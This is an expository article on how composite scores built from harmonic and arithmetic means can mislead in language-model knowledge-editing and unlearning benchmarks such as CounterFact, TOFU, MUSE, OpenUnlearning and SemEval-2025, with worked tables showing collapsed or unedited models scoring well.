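*S* also doesn't measure damage to the model's writing. KE-CF scored slightly higher than MEND-CF, but its text was far more repetitive, with an entropy of 383.0 against 570.0 (the unedited model's was 626.6). Entropy doesn't capture all of the damage either. ROME and constrained fine-tuning had almost identical entropies, 621.9 and 621.4, but Meng and colleagues found a difference in fluency when they asked 15 volunteers to compare texts from models edited with the two methods, over 50 edits. The volunteers tended to find ROME's text less fluent, though they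 were 1.8 times as likely to judge it more consistent with the new fact.

### Ten thousand edits

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced its successor, MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. They compared MEMIT with MEND, fine-tuning with weight decay (a penalty meant to limit forgetting), and ROME applied repeatedly, making 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J with each method.

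| Editor | ES | PS | NS | *S* | Entropy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 | 622.4 | 29.4 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 23.1 | 618.4 | 31.1 |
| ROME, repeated | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 589.6 | 3.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 | 293.9 | 15.9 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 619.9 | 40.1 |

These scores, too, match the harmonic means of their parts to within 0.1. MEMIT leads on every column except ES, where fine-tuning is half a point ahead, and NS, where MEND is ahead. MEND's NS is high because it left the model "nearly unchanged", as Meng and colleagues point out. The composite works as it should here, giving MEND 23.1, only 0.7 points more than the unedited model. Readers need the unedited row to see that MEND had almost no effect, because 23.1 alone could pass for a weak but genuine one.

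Fine-tuning has the second-highest score, although Meng and colleagues report "complete generation failure" and the entropy fell by more than half. A model can rank Honda above Apple as the next word and still be unable to write a sentence. All three parts of *S* test only such rankings, so no way of averaging them could have revealed the failure. The neighborhood score of 46.9 was some warning, since it is below what random preferences would produce, but it is far enough from zero that the harmonic mean is still 67.6.

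The scores for repeated ROME look like chance. This is an inference from the numbers; Meng and colleagues report only that ROME starts to degrade at 32 edits. All three measures are within half a point of 50, and ES and NS add up to 100.4, close to the 100 that a model that ignored its prompts would give. The consistency score of 3.3 means that the model's text shared almost no distinctive vocabulary with the reference texts. Entropy fell only slightly, perhaps because jumbled text need not be repetitive.

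A second test in the same paper gives stronger support. After 10,000 edits with facts from ZsRE, Meng and colleagues checked whether the model's most probable output was the correct answer. A model with random preferences would almost never pass this test. On unrelated facts, repeated ROME was right 0.9% of the time and the unedited GPT-J 27.0%. Their harmonic means were 2.6 and 26.4. On CounterFact, repeated ROME had scored more than twice as high as the unedited model.

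The ZsRE results also show that a score is hard to interpret without knowing its dataset. GPT-J answered only 27.0% of the unrelated questions correctly before editing, so an editor with perfect efficacy and generalization that left those answers unchanged would score 52.6. MEMIT's three measures were 96.7, 89.7 and 26.6, for a harmonic mean of about 51. That is close to the maximum for an editor that leaves unrelated answers unchanged, but it looks much worse than MEMIT's 85.8 on CounterFact.

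### Collapsed models in 2025

Baghel and colleagues tested whether repeating an edit several times makes it more complete. They made 1,000 CounterFact edits to each of three models and calculated the harmonic mean in two ways. One used Meng and colleagues' probability comparisons, and the other counted an answer only if it was the model's most probable next token. They also measured perplexity on 50 ordinary texts. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, and a very high value indicates that the model has collapsed.

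| Model | Editor | Score by comparison | Score by top answer | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 31.3 | not given | 55 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 64.0 | 1.0 | 7,070 |
| GPT-J | None | 37.3 | not given | 40 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 61.0 | 1.0 | 215,000 |
| Llama-2 7B | None | 19.7 | not given | 31 |
| Llama-2 7B | ROME | 55.0 | 0.0 | 14,500 |
| Llama-2 7B | MEMIT, 1 round | 83.7 | 50.7 | 42 |
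| Llama-2 7B | MEMIT, 2 rounds | 74.7 | 9.0 | 9,370 |
| Llama-2 7B | MEMIT, 4 rounds | 80.3 | 7.0 | 86,300 |

ROME destroyed all three models, yet all three had higher comparison scores than their unedited versions. The comparison score is even more misleading for MEMIT on Llama-2. The model still worked after one round of editing. After four rounds, its perplexity was about 2,000 times higher, but its comparison score was only 3.4 points lower. Anyone using that score to choose the number of rounds would have ranked the collapsed model a close second. The top-answer score, by contrast, fell from 50.7 to 7.0.

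Baghel and colleagues recognized these collapses from the perplexities and excluded the collapsed settings from their later experiments. Readers of a paper that reported only the comparison score could not have recognized the collapses.

In the same experiment on ZsRE, the unedited GPT-J had a harmonic mean of 77.3, far higher than on CounterFact, and the best edited version had 92.3. One pass of ROME wrecked the model, raising its perplexity to 393,000, but it still scored 80.0, above the unedited model. The scores were this close because the new answers in ZsRE are true, and the model preferred them in 91% of cases before any edit (*e*₀ = 0.91, compared with typically about 0.15 on CounterFact).

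A composite score can also depend on how the code for the harmonic mean handles zeros. On ZsRE, after two rounds of ROME, Llama-2 had an efficacy of 13%, a generalization of 11% and a specificity of 1% by top answer, for a score of 3. After three rounds, the measures were 22%, 16% and 0%, and the printed score was 18 when it should have been 0. Skipping the zero would give 18, and other rows with zeros fit the same explanation. In one of them, a collapsed GPT-2 XL had comparison scores of 0%, 0% and 67%, and a composite of 67. If the code skips zeros, losing the last point of specificity raises the score, even though people choose a harmonic mean so that a very low measure will pull the score down.

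A score can also fail to match its parts without being wrong. The parts printed for the unedited GPT-J on CounterFact give a score of 46.4, but the printed score is 37.3. Baghel and colleagues averaged their results over three sets of edits, which can produce such a gap if they computed a score for each set and then averaged the scores.

### RETS and the arithmetic mean

Some authors who build on CounterFact have replaced the harmonic mean with a plain average. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this and also corrects an omission in CounterFact's tests, which check whether an edit affects other subjects with the same property, but not whether it affects other facts about the edited subject. When Liu and colleagues used ROME to make Lionel Messi a native speaker of Chinese, the edited GPT-2 XL also placed him at the football club Shanghai Shenhua. Their editor, RETS,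 changes the model at the point where it processes the relation ("is a native speaker of") instead of the subject's name. With RETS, the model still placed Messi at FC Barcelona.

They added a fourth measure, relation specificity, for such cases and reported the arithmetic mean of all four. The harmonic means below are recomputed from their GPT-J results. PMET is another editor derived from ROME.

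| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Other subjects | Other facts about the subject | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 15.3 | 83.7 | 100.0 | 53.2 | 25.0 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 | 81.7 | 75.0 |
| PMET | 99.9 | 98.7 | 79.6 | 55.6 | 83.5 | 78.9 |
| RETS | 100.0 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 | 80.7 | 78.8 |

The new measure exposed a serious fault in ROME, but it also raised the scores of unedited models. Liu and colleagues took the reference answers from the unedited model's own outputs, so that model scores 100 on the new measure by construction. This raises its arithmetic mean from 37.6 on the first three measures to 53.2 on all four. The unedited GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 score 55.9 and 52.8.

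A method that barely works can therefore still get a middling score. On Llama-2, constrained fine-tuning made the new answer win in only 24.2% of cases, up from 13.8% without an edit. Its score was 55.6, about two thirds of RETS's 82.1 but less than 3 points above the unedited model's score.

On GPT-J, the arithmetic mean puts RETS, the paper's own method, behind both ROME and PMET, whereas the harmonic mean puts it ahead of ROME and level with PMET. Neither mean includes the drop in entropy from 621.7 to 542.4 after editing with RETS, which was larger than for any other editor tested on GPT-J.

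Other benchmarks add more tests. *UniEdit* (2025), which turns facts from the public database Wikidata into editing problems, compares benchmarks by the kinds of generalization and preservation they cover, and lists CounterFact as covering only rewordings and one kind of preservation. Broader coverage is useful, but including the extra tests in an arithmetic mean would favour the unedited model, as the fourth measure did here.

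### CHED and general ability

*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi et al., 2025) tests whether an edit survives in conversation. Its dataset, CHED, puts a sentence before each CounterFact prompt, often one related to the old answer. The paper also uses a stricter test of success, in which an edit counts only if the model's output, up to 50 tokens long, contains the new answer and not the old one. On Llama 3, MEMIT's success rate was 90.9% with no preceding sentence and 46.4% when that sentence contained the old answer.

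Park and colleagues' composite, Total Avg, includes general ability, measured on five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, language and code. The caption describes Total Avg as an average of efficacy, generalization, specificity and general ability but doesn't give weights. Based on the published numbers, they apparently averaged nine editing measures (seven for efficacy, one for generalization and one for specificity) and the five general benchmarks separately, then took the mean of the two results. Under this calculation, general ability has half of the total weight and specificity has one eighteenth.

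The table shows their results for Llama 3 after 1,000 edits, with the harmonic mean of the two halves added. CoRE is their method, EMMET is related to MEMIT, and FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

| Editor | Editing average | General ability | Total Avg | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 49.9 | 30.9 | 19.2 |
| FT-M | 63.4 | 16.6 | 40.0 | 26.3 |
| EMMET | 81.4 | 7.4 | 44.4 | 13.6 |
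| MEMIT | 74.2 | 47.1 | 60.7 | 57.6 |
| CoRE | 79.1 | 47.6 | 63.4 | 59.4 |

EMMET has the highest editing average, but it cut the model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, from 74.5% to 0.9%. Random guessing would do much better, so the edited model was probably no longer producing recognizable answers. Park and colleagues write that EMMET "completely breaks down" on specificity and general ability. Yet their composite places it 13.5 points above the unedited model, whereas the harmonic mean would place it 5.6 points below.

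On Mistral, the second model tested, EMMET and FT-M tie at a composite score of 42.4, even though EMMET makes stronger edits and does much more damage to the model. EMMET's editing average was 69.4, against 41.3 for FT-M, but it reduced general ability from 51.4 to 15.3, while FT-M reduced it only to 43.5.

The unedited model's 30.9 comes mainly from general ability, but the editing tests contribute too. When the preceding sentence contained the new answer, the unedited Llama 3 passed 40.1% of the efficacy tests, presumably by picking up the answer from the context. An editor with perfect efficacy and generalization that left everything else untouched would score only about 72, because the unedited model scores 48.1 on specificity and 49.9 on general ability. CoRE's 63.4 is therefore a much better result than it would be on a scale from 0 to 100.

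Park and colleagues also averaged efficacy, generalization and specificity on ZsRE, where FT-M scored 31.9 and another editor, JEEP, scored 24.4. FT-M had higher efficacy and generalization, but its specificity was 1.0, compared with 23.8 for JEEP and 30.3 for the unedited model. The harmonic mean would have reversed their order, with 2.9 for FT-M and 23.7 for JEEP. The table gives no average for the unedited model, but its three measures average 12.1.

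### Moir's two harmonic means

Kwon and colleagues studied how edits erode abilities such as mathematics and programming. Editing methods like MEMIT use a sample of text, usually from Wikipedia, to estimate which of the model's internal patterns to leave unchanged. Moir replaces that sample with text the model generates, which covers code and mathematics as well as encyclopedic prose.

Kwon and colleagues score editing and preservation separately. The edit score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization, specificity, fluency relative to the unedited model, and portability, which tests whether the model can use the new fact to answer other questions. The preservation score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. They chose this mean because a model that has lost one core capability "is not 'mostly preserved'".

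Their own figures show how much this choice matters. With Wikipedia as the sample, several thousand edits reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 88.2% to 0.2%. If its other five accuracies had stayed the same, the arithmetic mean would have fallen from 70.4 to 55.8 and the harmonic mean from 69.0 to 1.2. The harmonic mean can fall this far because a model that guesses gets almost nothing right on GSM8K or on the programming benchmark, HumanEval. The other four benchmarks are multiple-choice, so guessing still gets some answers right.

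The edit score is a harmonic mean, so it is most sensitive to its lowest component scores. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to OLMo-2 with the Wikipedia sample, efficacy was 0.891, portability was 0.266 and the edit score was 0.509. At these values, a small gain in portability raises the edit score about 11 times as much as an equal gain in efficacy. Two editors with different edit scores may therefore differ mainly in portability.

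Kwon and colleagues list the neighborhood score under the conventions of ROME and MEMIT, but their definition requires every token of the old answer to be the model's top prediction. This test is harder than ROME's, so their specificity of 0.521 for OLMo-2 is not comparable to ROME's 78.9 for GPT-J.

In one experiment, Kwon and colleagues added the edit score to the preservation score, after averaging each over four numbers of edits. They used this total to choose among five ways to start the self-generated text, whose totals ranged from 1.006 to 1.093. The paper defines the preservation score with raw accuracies, but the preservation scores in the table for this experiment are too high for that. They reach 0.942, while the unedited model's raw accuracies give only 0.609. The table probably uses each accuracy divided by the unedited model's, because this gives 0.906 for the chosen variant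 after 1,000 edits, close to the printed 0.908.

On that scale, the unedited model has a preservation score of exactly 1, so its total is at least 1.00 even if its edit score is 0. The weakest variant's total is only 1.006. The totals can still help rank the five variants, since each made the same numbers of edits.

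## Scores for unlearning

A forgetting score can be too high, unlike an efficacy score for editing, where higher is always better because an edit has a definite target. Even the ideal model, trained only on the retain set, gets part of the forget set right, because the questions contain hints and many answers follow a common pattern. Maini and colleagues measured answers with ROUGE, which here is roughly the share of the reference answer's words that the model reproduces in order. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on questions about the invented authors before training on them and 0.98 after. A model that scores 0.05 after unlearning therefore scores below the ideal model, and its unusual failures on one author may reveal that someone removed that author.

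### TOFU's two axes

Maini and colleagues score forgetting by comparing the unlearned model with the retain-only model. For each question in the forget set, they calculate a truth ratio:

*R* = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded correct answer)

*R* uses probabilities adjusted for answer length. GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers, which keep the correct answer's sentence pattern but change the fact. *R* is well below 1 if the model knows the answer and about 1 if it has no preference between the correct and wrong answers.

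A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two models' truth ratios over the whole forget set. It finds the largest gap, *D*, between their cumulative distributions, and gives the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is TOFU's forget quality. It is close to 0 when the two distributions clearly differ. Maini and colleagues test truth ratios instead of plain probabilities because two retain-only models trained with different random seeds can assign different probabilities to the same answer.

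The do-nothing control, a Llama-2-7B trained on all 200 authors, fails this test, with a forget quality of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the largest forget set. But the models that reached a high forget quality on the larger forget sets had become unusable, which only the second axis shows.

That axis, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine numbers. Maini and colleagues use three sets of questions, about the retained authors, real authors and world facts. On each set they measure the probability of the correct answer, ROUGE, and 1 − *R* (or 0 if *R* is above 1). The last measure guards against wrecked models because, unlike a multiple-choice test, it gives no credit for guessing. A model that assigns every answer the same probability has *R* = 1 and scores 0 on this measure, which makes the harmonic mean 0.

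Partial damage is easier to miss because model utility has nine terms. If one term falls to 0.1 and the others stay at 1, model utility is still 9/(8 + 10), or 0.5. It is also 0.5 if all three measures on the retained authors fall to 0.25 and the other six stay at 1. One run on Llama-2-7B showed a similar pattern, with ROUGE falling sharply on the retained authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on world facts.

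### Why a p-value should not be averaged with an accuracy

One reason to report forget quality and utility separately is that forget quality is a p-value, so it depends on the number of questions as well as on the size of the difference. TOFU's three forget sets have 40, 200 and 400 questions. If the largest gap between the two distributions is 0.15 on each set, the p-values are about 0.8, 0.02 and 0.0002. The model is equally far from the ideal in all three cases, but averaging forget quality with utility would make the first look like a success and the last like a failure.

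The scale also hides progress. A method that raises forget quality from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴ has brought the model much closer to the retain-only model, but both values are effectively 0 in any mean.

Among successful models, differences in the p-value are mostly noise. If two independent samples come from the same distribution, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. TOFU's two samples use the same questions, which tends to raise the p-value, but a perfect method could still get 0.4 in one run and 0.9 in another. With a utility of 1, the harmonic mean would be 0.57 in the first run and 0.95 in the second.

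### MUSE's separate measures

*MUSE* (2024) is a benchmark for removing books and news articles from a model, and it reports six properties separately. The first four are whether the model still reproduces the text word for word, whether it can still answer questions about facts in the text, whether an outsider can tell the text was in the training data, and whether the model remains useful. The other two are how well a method works with larger forget sets and with a series of removal requests. GPT-4 wrote the questions about facts, which common knowledge alone should not be enough to answer, so a model that was not trained on the text should do badly.

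The privacy measure would be hard to put into a mean. It uses a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's confidence whether a text was in its training data. The attack's success is measured by its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, and the score is

(AUC<sub>unlearned</sub> − AUC<sub>retain-only</sub>) / AUC<sub>retain-only</sub>

usually given as a percentage. The ideal is 0. A negative value indicates that the model has forgotten too little, and a positive value that it has forgotten too much. Averaging such scores over methods or datasets could cancel two opposite failures, and a composite would first have to turn the score into a distance from 0.

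### OpenUnlearning's aggregate

Dorna and colleagues built a composite score from three parts modelled on the ranking in the SemEval-2025 unlearning contest. Each part is a harmonic mean, and the composite is the harmonic mean of the three.

- **Memorization** combines four measures of what the model still knows about the forget set, each subtracted from 1 so that higher means more forgetting. They are the share of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model predicts exactly, how little of the answer it needs to see before it can complete the rest, the probability of a reworded answer, and a version of the truth ratio.
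- **Privacy** combines four membership inference attacks. Each is scored by how closely the result matches the retain-only model's.
- **Utility** combines TOFU's nine-part model utility with fluency, which a classifier measures by checking whether replies to forget-set questions are gibberish. Dorna and colleagues scale the utility measures so that the original model scores 1.

A harmonic mean of harmonic means is a weighted harmonic mean of the underlying measures, with weights that depend on how the measures are grouped. Each memorization and privacy measure has a weight of 1/12, fluency has 1/6, and each of TOFU's nine utility measures has 1/54. The three measures on the retained authors, where damage tends to appear first, have a combined weight of only 1/18. If a method cut all three from 1 to 0.2 and was perfect on everything else, its aggregate would be 0.82.

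The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B after unlearning 20 authors. The last two columns give the same models' scores under other formulas. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. RMU pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a random vector. AltPO trains the model to give plausible alternative answers, and the two Idk methods train it to say it doesn't know.

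| Model or method | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Aggregate | Without privacy | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Retain-only model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
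| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

The do-nothing control scores 0.00, as it should. The ideal model scores only 0.58, because it can still predict many words of the answers and so has a memorization score of 0.31. SimNPO's 0.53 is 91% of the ideal model's score, although it looks mediocre on its own.

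A faulty model could score higher than the ideal, retain-only model. The aggregate weights its three parts equally, so a model with perfect memorization and utility scores would outscore the retain-only model once its privacy score passed about 0.32. The faulty model would reproduce nothing from the forget set, but membership inference attacks would show that it behaves very differently from a model that never saw that data.

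None of the eight methods scored above the ideal, but forgetting too much raised some scores. RMU lost 39% of the original model's utility yet scored within 0.01 of SimNPO, which lost none. Capping the memorization score at the retain-only model's 0.31 would lower RMU's composite score from 0.52 to 0.44 and SimNPO's only from 0.53 to 0.52.

### What the harmonic mean prevents

Dorna and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because they wanted a high score to require "strong performance in all constituent parts". It handles GradDiff well. This method made the model forget far too much, and its privacy score of 0.003 pulled the aggregate down to 0.009. An arithmetic mean would have ranked it second of the eight methods.

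This protection works only if the formula includes the measure on which a method fails. Without privacy, GradDiff ranks first, with 0.87. Dorna and colleagues still list 0.58 for the retain-only model, but the harmonic mean of its two remaining parts is about 0.47. Six of the eight methods score higher than that, so the formula would rank them above the model they are supposed to imitate.

Dorna and colleagues used the same two-part formula to choose each method's settings. They left the privacy measures out of the tuning because these need a retain-only model, which a developer would not normally have. The tuning therefore favored settings that forget too much, which the final score penalizes. GradDiff, AltPO, IdkDPO and NPO all score above 0.5 on memorization but 0.06 or less on privacy.

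For a harmonic mean to expose a failure, the failing score must also be able to come close to 0. In another part of the same paper, Dorna and colleagues rated 12 measures of forgetting by faithfulness (how well a measure separates models that learned the forget set from models that did not) and robustness (how well its results hold up after later changes to the model). They combined the two ratings in a harmonic mean because, they wrote, a measure with a constant value would be robust but "entirely unfaithful". But they measured faithfulness by AUC, on which a constant measure scores 0.5. If its robustness is 1, its harmonic mean is 0.67. Two of the 12 real measures scored lower, at 0.61 and 0.66, and a third scored 0.67.

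### Progress measured from the original model

An aggregate whose ideal is 0.58 invites rescaling. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, convert each forgetting measure *m* into progress from the original model towards the retain-only one:

progress = |*m*<sub>unlearned</sub> − *m*<sub>original</sub>| / |*m*<sub>retain-only</sub> − *m*<sub>original</sub>|

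They clip the result at 1. Their Forget Score is the harmonic mean of the progress on all forgetting measures, and their Unlearning Score is the harmonic mean of the Forget Score and a utility measure. The original model, with no unlearning applied, has a Forget Score of 0, and the retain-only model has a Forget Score of 1.

Because the numerator is an absolute value, the score also counts movement away from the ideal as progress. The clearest case is WMDP, a set of four-option questions about hazardous knowledge. Tang and Khanna used its cybersecurity questions to test unlearning on Zephyr-7B, which got 44% right before unlearning. No retain-only model exists for this task, so they used the chance level of 25% instead. They measured utility by accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The table shows three of their results and four calculated cases.

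| Model | Cybersecurity accuracy | Forget Score | MMLU accuracy | Unlearning Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (calculated) | 0.440 | 0 | 0.581 | 0 |
| Ideal result (calculated) | 0.250 | 1 | 0.581 | 0.735 |
| More hazardous model (calculated) | 0.630 | 1 | 0.581 | 0.735 |
| Wrecked model that guesses (calculated) | 0.250 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.400 |
| RMU | 0.282 | 0.832 | 0.571 | 0.677 |
| SimNPO with their method | 0.260 | 0.949 | 0.522 | 0.674 |
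| UNDIAL | 0.365 | 0.395 | 0.538 | 0.456 |

Under the formula as printed, a model that became much better at the hazardous questions would tie with the ideal result and beat every method tested. All the tested methods lowered accuracy on those questions, so the error in the formula did not affect the published ranking. A model so damaged that it only guesses would score 0.40, not far below UNDIAL's 0.46, because guessing gets the maximum score for forgetting and 25% on MMLU.

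On TOFU, one of the four forgetting measures is the logarithm of forget quality. The logarithm makes differences between tiny p-values visible, but it also lets them raise the score a lot. The published scores for Llama-3.1-8B imply that the original model's p-value was about 10⁻²⁵ and that RMU raised it to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that p-value the model still clearly differs from the retain-only one, yet the change counts as 44% of the way to the ideal. RMU's other three measures reached or passed the ideal, and its Forget Score was 0.76. Because the score uses an absolute value, a model with a p-value of 10⁻⁵¹, far lower than the original's, would get full credit for forget quality.

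Clipping at 1 also gives full credit for excessive forgetting. The best method on this model combined SimNPO with Tang and Khanna's own method, CLReg, which pushes the model's internal representations of the forget set away from those of the retain set. It had a Forget Score of 0.97 and a privacy leak of +55, which indicates that it forgot too much. SimNPO alone had a privacy leak of −49, so adding CLReg replaced one privacy failure with a slightly larger one in the opposite direction. The Unlearning Score, which leaves out privacy leakage, still rose from 0.77 to 0.81.

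Tang and Khanna report privacy leakage beside the composite, so readers can see when one improves without the other. On MUSE's book data, adding CLReg to GradDiff raised the Forget Score from 0.31 to the maximum of 1.0, but the privacy leak only moved from −60 to −57. The model had stopped reproducing the books, but an outsider could still tell that it had been trained on them.

They also tested how readable the answers to forget-set questions were as they increased *λ*, the strength of CLReg. These are the results for SimNPO on Llama-3.2-3B:

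| *λ* | Unlearning Score | Probability that text is clean | Share of the most frequent four-token sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.688 | 0.868 | 0.056 |
| 0.3 | 0.766 | 0.887 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.228 |
| 1.0 | 0.785 | 0.585 | 0.474 |
| 2.0 | 0.780 | 0.481 | 0.618 |

The composite is highest at *λ* = 1, where a single four-token sequence makes up nearly half of the output. It is only 0.019 lower at *λ* = 0.3, where the text is slightly cleaner than without CLReg. Tang and Khanna acknowledge that the score is "blind to output usability", because degenerate text doesn't reproduce the forgotten answers either. They still consider the gains at *λ* = 1 real, because the model also leaked less and was harder to retrain on the forgotten facts. The damage was mostly confined to forget-set questions, and none of 13 measures of general ability fell by more than 0.037. Whether gibberish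 is an acceptable answer depends on the use, but the composite alone doesn't show that the model produces it.

The harmonic mean treats forgetting and retention symmetrically, so it can also give similar scores to models with very different results after several removal requests. After four rounds on MUSE's news data, SimNPO alone had a Forget Score of 1.00, meaning the model had forgotten everything requested, but a retained-knowledge score of only 0.30. With CLReg, the scores were 0.60 and 0.41. The first model had lost more than a third of the retained knowledge it had after the first round, while the second had lost almost none. Their Unlearning Scores were 0.46 and 0.49.

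### Distance from the ideal

The faults in the progress formula disappear if the formula measures how far the unlearned model is from the retain-only model:

1 − |*m*<sub>unlearned</sub> − *m*<sub>retain-only</sub>| / |*m*<sub>original</sub> − *m*<sub>retain-only</sub>|

with negative values set to 0. Doing nothing still scores 0 and the ideal still scores 1. But a Zephyr-7B that improved to 63% on the cybersecurity questions would now score 0, and one that fell to 10% by avoiding correct answers would score 0.21.

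*AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a composite of this kind, called Tug-of-War, for image classifiers. It multiplies three terms, one each for the forget, retain and test sets. Each term is 1 minus the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned model and a model retrained without the forget set. When the task is to forget a whole class of images, the original model classifies nearly all of them correctly and the retrained model none, so leaving the model unchanged scores about 0. A badly damaged model also scores low, because it gets the retained classes wrong.

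The result would be very different if the forget set were a random sample of images. The ResNet-18 image classifier used in some of these experiments correctly classifies about 95% of images it has never seen, so a retrained model would also classify about 95% of the forgotten images correctly. The original model would then score about 0.95 without any unlearning. Tug-of-War doesn't correct for this, whereas the formula above does, by dividing by the original model's distance from the ideal.

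Kwon, Kim and colleagues also scored the ideal, a retrained model, by comparing retrained models that started from different random seeds. On the CIFAR-100 dataset, these models averaged 0.985 and the team's own method scored 0.988 at its standard strength. By this measure, the method was as close to a retrained model as another retrained model would be.

For language models, *AI Engram* uses Dorna and colleagues' three-part aggregate on the same model and forget set, but rescales the memorization measures so that the original model scores 0 on memorization and the retain-only model scores 1. The two models' aggregate scores are 0.000 and 0.998, so the aggregate is anchored and its ideal is no longer 0.58. Rescaling produces exact zeros, and a harmonic mean needs a rule for them. Replacing a zero with a tiny constant such as 10⁻⁶ is safe, because the result stays near 0 whatever the other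 parts are. Skipping the zero, as some editing code appears to do, would remove the penalty.

The next table compares the two sets of results. Some of the rescaled aggregates are recomputed from their three parts.

| Model or method | Aggregate, 2025 | Rescaled aggregate, 2026 | Privacy, 2025 | Privacy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Retain-only model | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
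| SimNPO | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| UNDIAL | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| AltPO | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| NPO | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| IdkDPO | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| IdkNLL | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| GradDiff | 0.009 | 0.23 | 0.003 | 0.15 |

Rescaling explains only part of SimNPO's rise from 0.53 to 0.95. With SimNPO's 2025 privacy and utility scores, a perfect memorization score would raise the aggregate only to 0.84. The rest comes from the rise in its privacy score from 0.63 to 0.92. AltPO's rise from 0.15 to 0.95 comes almost entirely from privacy. Its privacy score rose from 0.06 to 0.95 while the original model's fell, so a more lenient scale cannot explain the rise. The two papers probably evaluated AltPO at different settings, and the 2025 settings came from a search that did not penalize excessive forgetting.

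## A contest decided by an average: SemEval-2025 unlearning

Dorna and colleagues modelled their three-part aggregate on the ranking in a 2025 unlearning contest, part of SemEval, an annual series of language-processing contests. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) report the contest's rules and results in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*. The final score covered memorization, privacy and utility, but the organisers combined them with an arithmetic mean. On the larger of the two models, an entry that had lost most of its measurable general knowledge outscored the winner, and only a gate kept it from first place.

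### Three tasks and one formula

The organisers took two versions of the open language model OLMo, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, and trained both to memorize 1,387 documents. About half of the documents formed the forget set and the rest formed the retain set. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *LUME*, describe the documents, which belong to three tasks:

- 393 short stories, which a language model wrote for the benchmark
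- 405 biographies of invented people, with details such as phone numbers, home addresses and Social Security numbers
- 589 biographies of real people from Wikipedia

Each team submitted code, and the organisers ran it on documents the team had not seen. If they had released those documents, a team could have trained a fresh OLMo on the retain set alone instead of unlearning anything.

The final score is

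(task aggregate + privacy score + MMLU accuracy) / 3

The task aggregate is the harmonic mean of 12 measures. For each task, the organisers use ROUGE to score the model's completions of partial documents and exact match to score its answers to questions. They run both tests on the forget and retain sets, and subtract the forget-set scores from 1.

The privacy score comes from a membership inference attack that tries to tell Wikipedia biographies in the forget set from similar ones that the model never saw. The score is

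1 − 2 · |AUC − 0.5|

which is 1 if the attack does no better than guessing. It is 0 if the attack separates the two groups perfectly, whether the model predicts the forgotten texts far better than the unseen ones or far worse.

For the 7B model, the organisers also required entries to keep MMLU accuracy above 0.371, which is 75% of the original model's 0.494.

### What the extreme cases score

The unmodified 7B model reproduces the whole forget set, so its task aggregate is 0. The attack always succeeds, so its privacy score is also 0. Averaging these two zeros with its MMLU accuracy of 0.494 gives a final score of 0.165. *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Bronec and Helcl, 2025) reports 0.170 for the unmodified model, with a slightly higher MMLU accuracy.

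A wrecked model also has a task aggregate of 0, because it reproduces nothing from the retain set. But it predicts every biography equally badly, so the attack does no better than guessing and the privacy score is about 1. With MMLU accuracy at the chance level of 0.25, the final score is 1.25/3, or 0.417, which is two and a half times the score of an unmodified model.

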